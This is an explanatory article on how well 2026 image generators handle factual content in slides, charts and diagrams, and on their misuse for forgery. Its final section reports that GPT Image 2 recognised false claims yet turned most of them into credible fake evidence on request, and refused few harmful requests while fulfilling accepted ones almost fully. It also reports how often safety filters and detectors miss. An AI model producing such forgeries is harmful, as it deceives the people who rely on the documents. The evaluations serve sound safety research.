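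Some of the 20-point gap in math answers between GPT Image 2 and GPT-5.2 probably comes from errors in drawing rather than reasoning. A minus sign lost in drawing makes a valid step invalid. GPT Image 1.5 got 1.1% of the math answers right at the low quality setting and 52.0% at medium, and the setting surely doesn't change the model's knowledge of algebra. The researchers checked legibility separately, but they report that check only for the other models.

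### Slides, charts and diagrams

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) tests the knowledge behind a design more directly. The benchmark has 400 prompts for slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. A quarter of them test knowledge of physics, chemistry, mathematics, history or the arts, and deliberately omit key facts. One asks for a slide about "elephant toothpaste", a foaming chemistry demonstration, that includes a balanced equation and a table of catalysts with plausible reaction rates. The prompt doesn't mention that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, so the model has to supply that fact.

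Each prompt comes with ten easy and ten hard yes-or-no questions, which a model judge answers by looking at the picture. The score for each set of ten is

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × errors),

so one mistake costs 20 points out of 100 and five mistakes reduce the score to zero. The benchmark predates GPT Image 2, but *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a report on an open image model, gives its results. These are the scores on the hard questions:

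| Model | Layout | Attributes | Text | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 83.9 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.2 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 76.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 26.0 | 35.9 |

Knowledge is GPT Image 2's weakest area. It beats Google's Nano Banana Pro by more than 16 points on layout and on attributes such as color and number, but trails it by 8.4 points on knowledge. A designer who already has the facts would therefore do better with GPT Image 2, while someone who wants the model to supply them has some reason to prefer Nano Banana Pro.

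GPT Image 2's score of 74.2 means that the average picture lost 25.8 points. Each error deducts at most 20 points, so the model made at least 1.3 errors per ten hard knowledge questions. No picture can lose more than 100 points, so at least 25.8% of the pictures had one or more errors. The share is higher unless every faulty picture had at least five errors. Some of these errors may be the judge's mistakes, although Li and colleagues report that it agreed closely with people.

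GPT Image 2 improves on GPT Image 1.5 mostly in the details. *InfoVis* (2026) cites the official leaderboard for slides, where the score on easy questions rose from 89.2 to 95.0 and the score on hard ones from 40.8 to 84.0. A quick look at a slide is more like the easy questions, so it would miss most of the difference between the two models.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would be a better test of data graphics, but there is no published result for GPT Image 2 in its original study or in two later comparisons. The benchmark, released in January, has 600 prompts for 30 types of infographic. Each infographic is checked with about nine questions, and the study reports both the share of questions a model passes and the share of infographics that pass every question. Nano Banana Pro, the best model in those comparisons that works without added planning or repair, passed 90% of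 the questions but got only 49% of the infographics entirely right.

The older GPT Image 1.5 passed 55% of the questions and got 12% of the infographics right. It scored 80% on decoration but only 38% on whether all the data appeared, a combination that makes a bad chart look good. GPT Image 2 may well have closed much of this gap, as it did on BizGenEval, but nobody should assume this without a test.

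There is even less evidence on scientific diagrams. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) introduced SciDraw-Bench in June. Each of its 32 tasks lists the labels and relations a correct figure must contain. A judge checks, for example, whether a molecule that inhibits another is shown activating it. Chen names invented entities and reversed relations among the typical failures but doesn't count them. The pilot compared three systems on eight tasks, and GPT Image 2 was not one of them. The winner, SciDraw AI, can run on different image models, so its score is weak evidence of how well any one of them performs.

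### What planning, search and self-checking change

Thinking mode, in which a reasoning model plans the image, ought to reduce factual errors. However, OpenAI's system card compares results with and without it only on safety, so estimates of its effect on accuracy have to come from other systems.

*Thinking in Pictures* (2026) measured the effects of planning and self-checking separately on 200 reasoning tasks. Written planning raised the score of a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image by 7.4 points out of 100. Having the model check and revise its own picture once raised the score by 7.0 points, and doing so twice raised it by 9.4. The margins of error overlap, so the second round may have added nothing.

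The open model BAGEL gained 6.1 points from planning and 3.7 from one round of checking, but after two rounds it scored 3.2 points lower than with no checking. If a model assesses its own picture incorrectly, its revisions can evidently make a good picture worse. Planning didn't significantly help a third system, built on Qwen-Image-Edit. Thinking mode's results are probably closer to Gemini's than to BAGEL's, since OpenAI's reasoning models are strong, but this is a guess.

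The strength of the planner matters a great deal. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, the planner, directs an image generator. The system scored 64.7 on BizGenEval with a Nemotron model as the planner and 86.0 with GPT-6 directing the same generator. The report lists 83.2 for GPT Image 2. It includes no score for the generator alone, so the experiment does not show how much planning adds.

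Checking also works better when the system has something definite to check against. InfoAgent records which source passage supports each fact, draws exact text and charts as editable objects, and repairs whatever fails its checks. On IGenBench, the repairs raised the share of fully correct infographics from 45% to 59%. On a second test of 200 requests, all supplied with evidence, the repairs raised the share of pages that met every requirement from 23.5% to 28.5%. More than 70% of those pages still failed at least one requirement, so an infographic isn't safe to publish unread even if it has good sources and has been through a round of repairs.

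A self-check can only catch errors that the checker can detect. If the planner dates a treaty to 1951 and the image shows 1951, the check will pass even if the date is wrong. Web search can expose such errors by supplying outside evidence, provided the system finds the right page and reads it correctly.

Search matters most for recent events. GPT Image 2's knowledge cutoff is December 2025, so Instant mode has no access to a company's results for the first quarter of 2026. A request for a chart of them may produce older or invented figures that are as legible as correct ones. Search doesn't fully solve the problem. When Axios requested a front page of current headlines, the request brought up old articles. The safest course is to paste the figures into the prompt, so that the model only has to copy them.

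None of the benchmarks above would reveal that a model's knowledge was a year out of date. BizGenEval's knowledge prompts concern subjects such as chemistry and history, and the June study used school science, math problems and passages that contain their own answers.

### False claims and forged documents

The same abilities can help people make falsehoods look real. A fake receipt with a plausible shop name, correct arithmetic and sharp type may pass a quick look, whereas garbled prices would give it away. The same is true of fake screenshots of conversations and fake official notices.

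*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT Image 2 identified every false claim in the test when asked, yet turned 77% of them into credible-looking evidence on direct request.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a wider range of harm. Its 669 requests are for pictures that may look harmless but could help someone do harm, such as a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication. It sorts them into five uses: guiding dangerous actions, fabricating evidence, imitating digital interfaces, borrowing an institution's authority, and presenting harmful messages persuasively.

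GPT Image 2 refused 36 of the harmful requests (5.38%), the highest rate among eleven image generators, which averaged 2.45%. It was also the best at carrying out the requests it accepted, averaging 4.93 out of 5 for how fully the picture realized the harmful purpose. Across the eleven models, those that followed prompts more faithfully also tended to produce more harmful pictures, so filters become more important as text and layout improve.

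Forged evidence was less convincing than other kinds of harmful image. Averaged over all the models, it scored 3.57 out of 5 for how usable it would be, compared with 4.09 for persuasive material. Real documents follow conventions that a model can get wrong, and a forger needs all of them right. But people who compared images with text versions of the same content thought the image added most in fabricated evidence and imitation interfaces. A false bank record in plain text persuades few people, so even an imperfect image is much more useful to a fraudster.

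These scores come from three model judges, whose marks closely tracked human ratings on 300 pictures. The scores measure how useful a picture appears, not whether anyone has used one to deceive. The requests also don't reflect what people usually ask for.

OpenAI's own safety figures look much better. Its filters screen the request, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. In tests with prompts designed to provoke violations, they caught 96.1% of the violating images from Instant mode and 87.5% of those from thinking mode. Thinking mode produced fewer such images, so the share that would have got through was nearly the same, at 0.87% and 0.84% of all images generated.

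The two sets of results don't contradict each other. OpenAI counted an image as safe if it followed the company's policies or a filter caught it, while Zhu and colleagues asked what a picture could be used for. A fake notice might pass OpenAI's standard and do badly by theirs. OpenAI doesn't report forged documents as a separate category, so its figures can't show how well the filters handle them.

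The system card treats the accuracy of infographics as a danger only in biology. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review images made from prompts about dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few of them accurate enough to give a novice some help. In response, OpenAI introduced a biological safety policy specifically for images, which it applies to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

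Filters from other developers are a weak second line of defense. Zhu and colleagues tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 harmful pictures, and the best caught 44%. Their own method, which uses GPT-5.4 to answer specific questions about what a picture could be used for, caught 90.8% and flagged none of 200 harmless pictures.

OpenAI relies on two marks to identify the origin of images it lets through: C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record stored with the file that identifies how the image was made, and an invisible watermark in the picture itself, which OpenAI's internal tools can help detect. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem. A mark can show that a receipt came from ChatGPT, but a receipt without one may still be a forgery, because other generators may leave no mark. Anyone relying on such a document should confirm it with the shop or bank that supposedly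 issued it.
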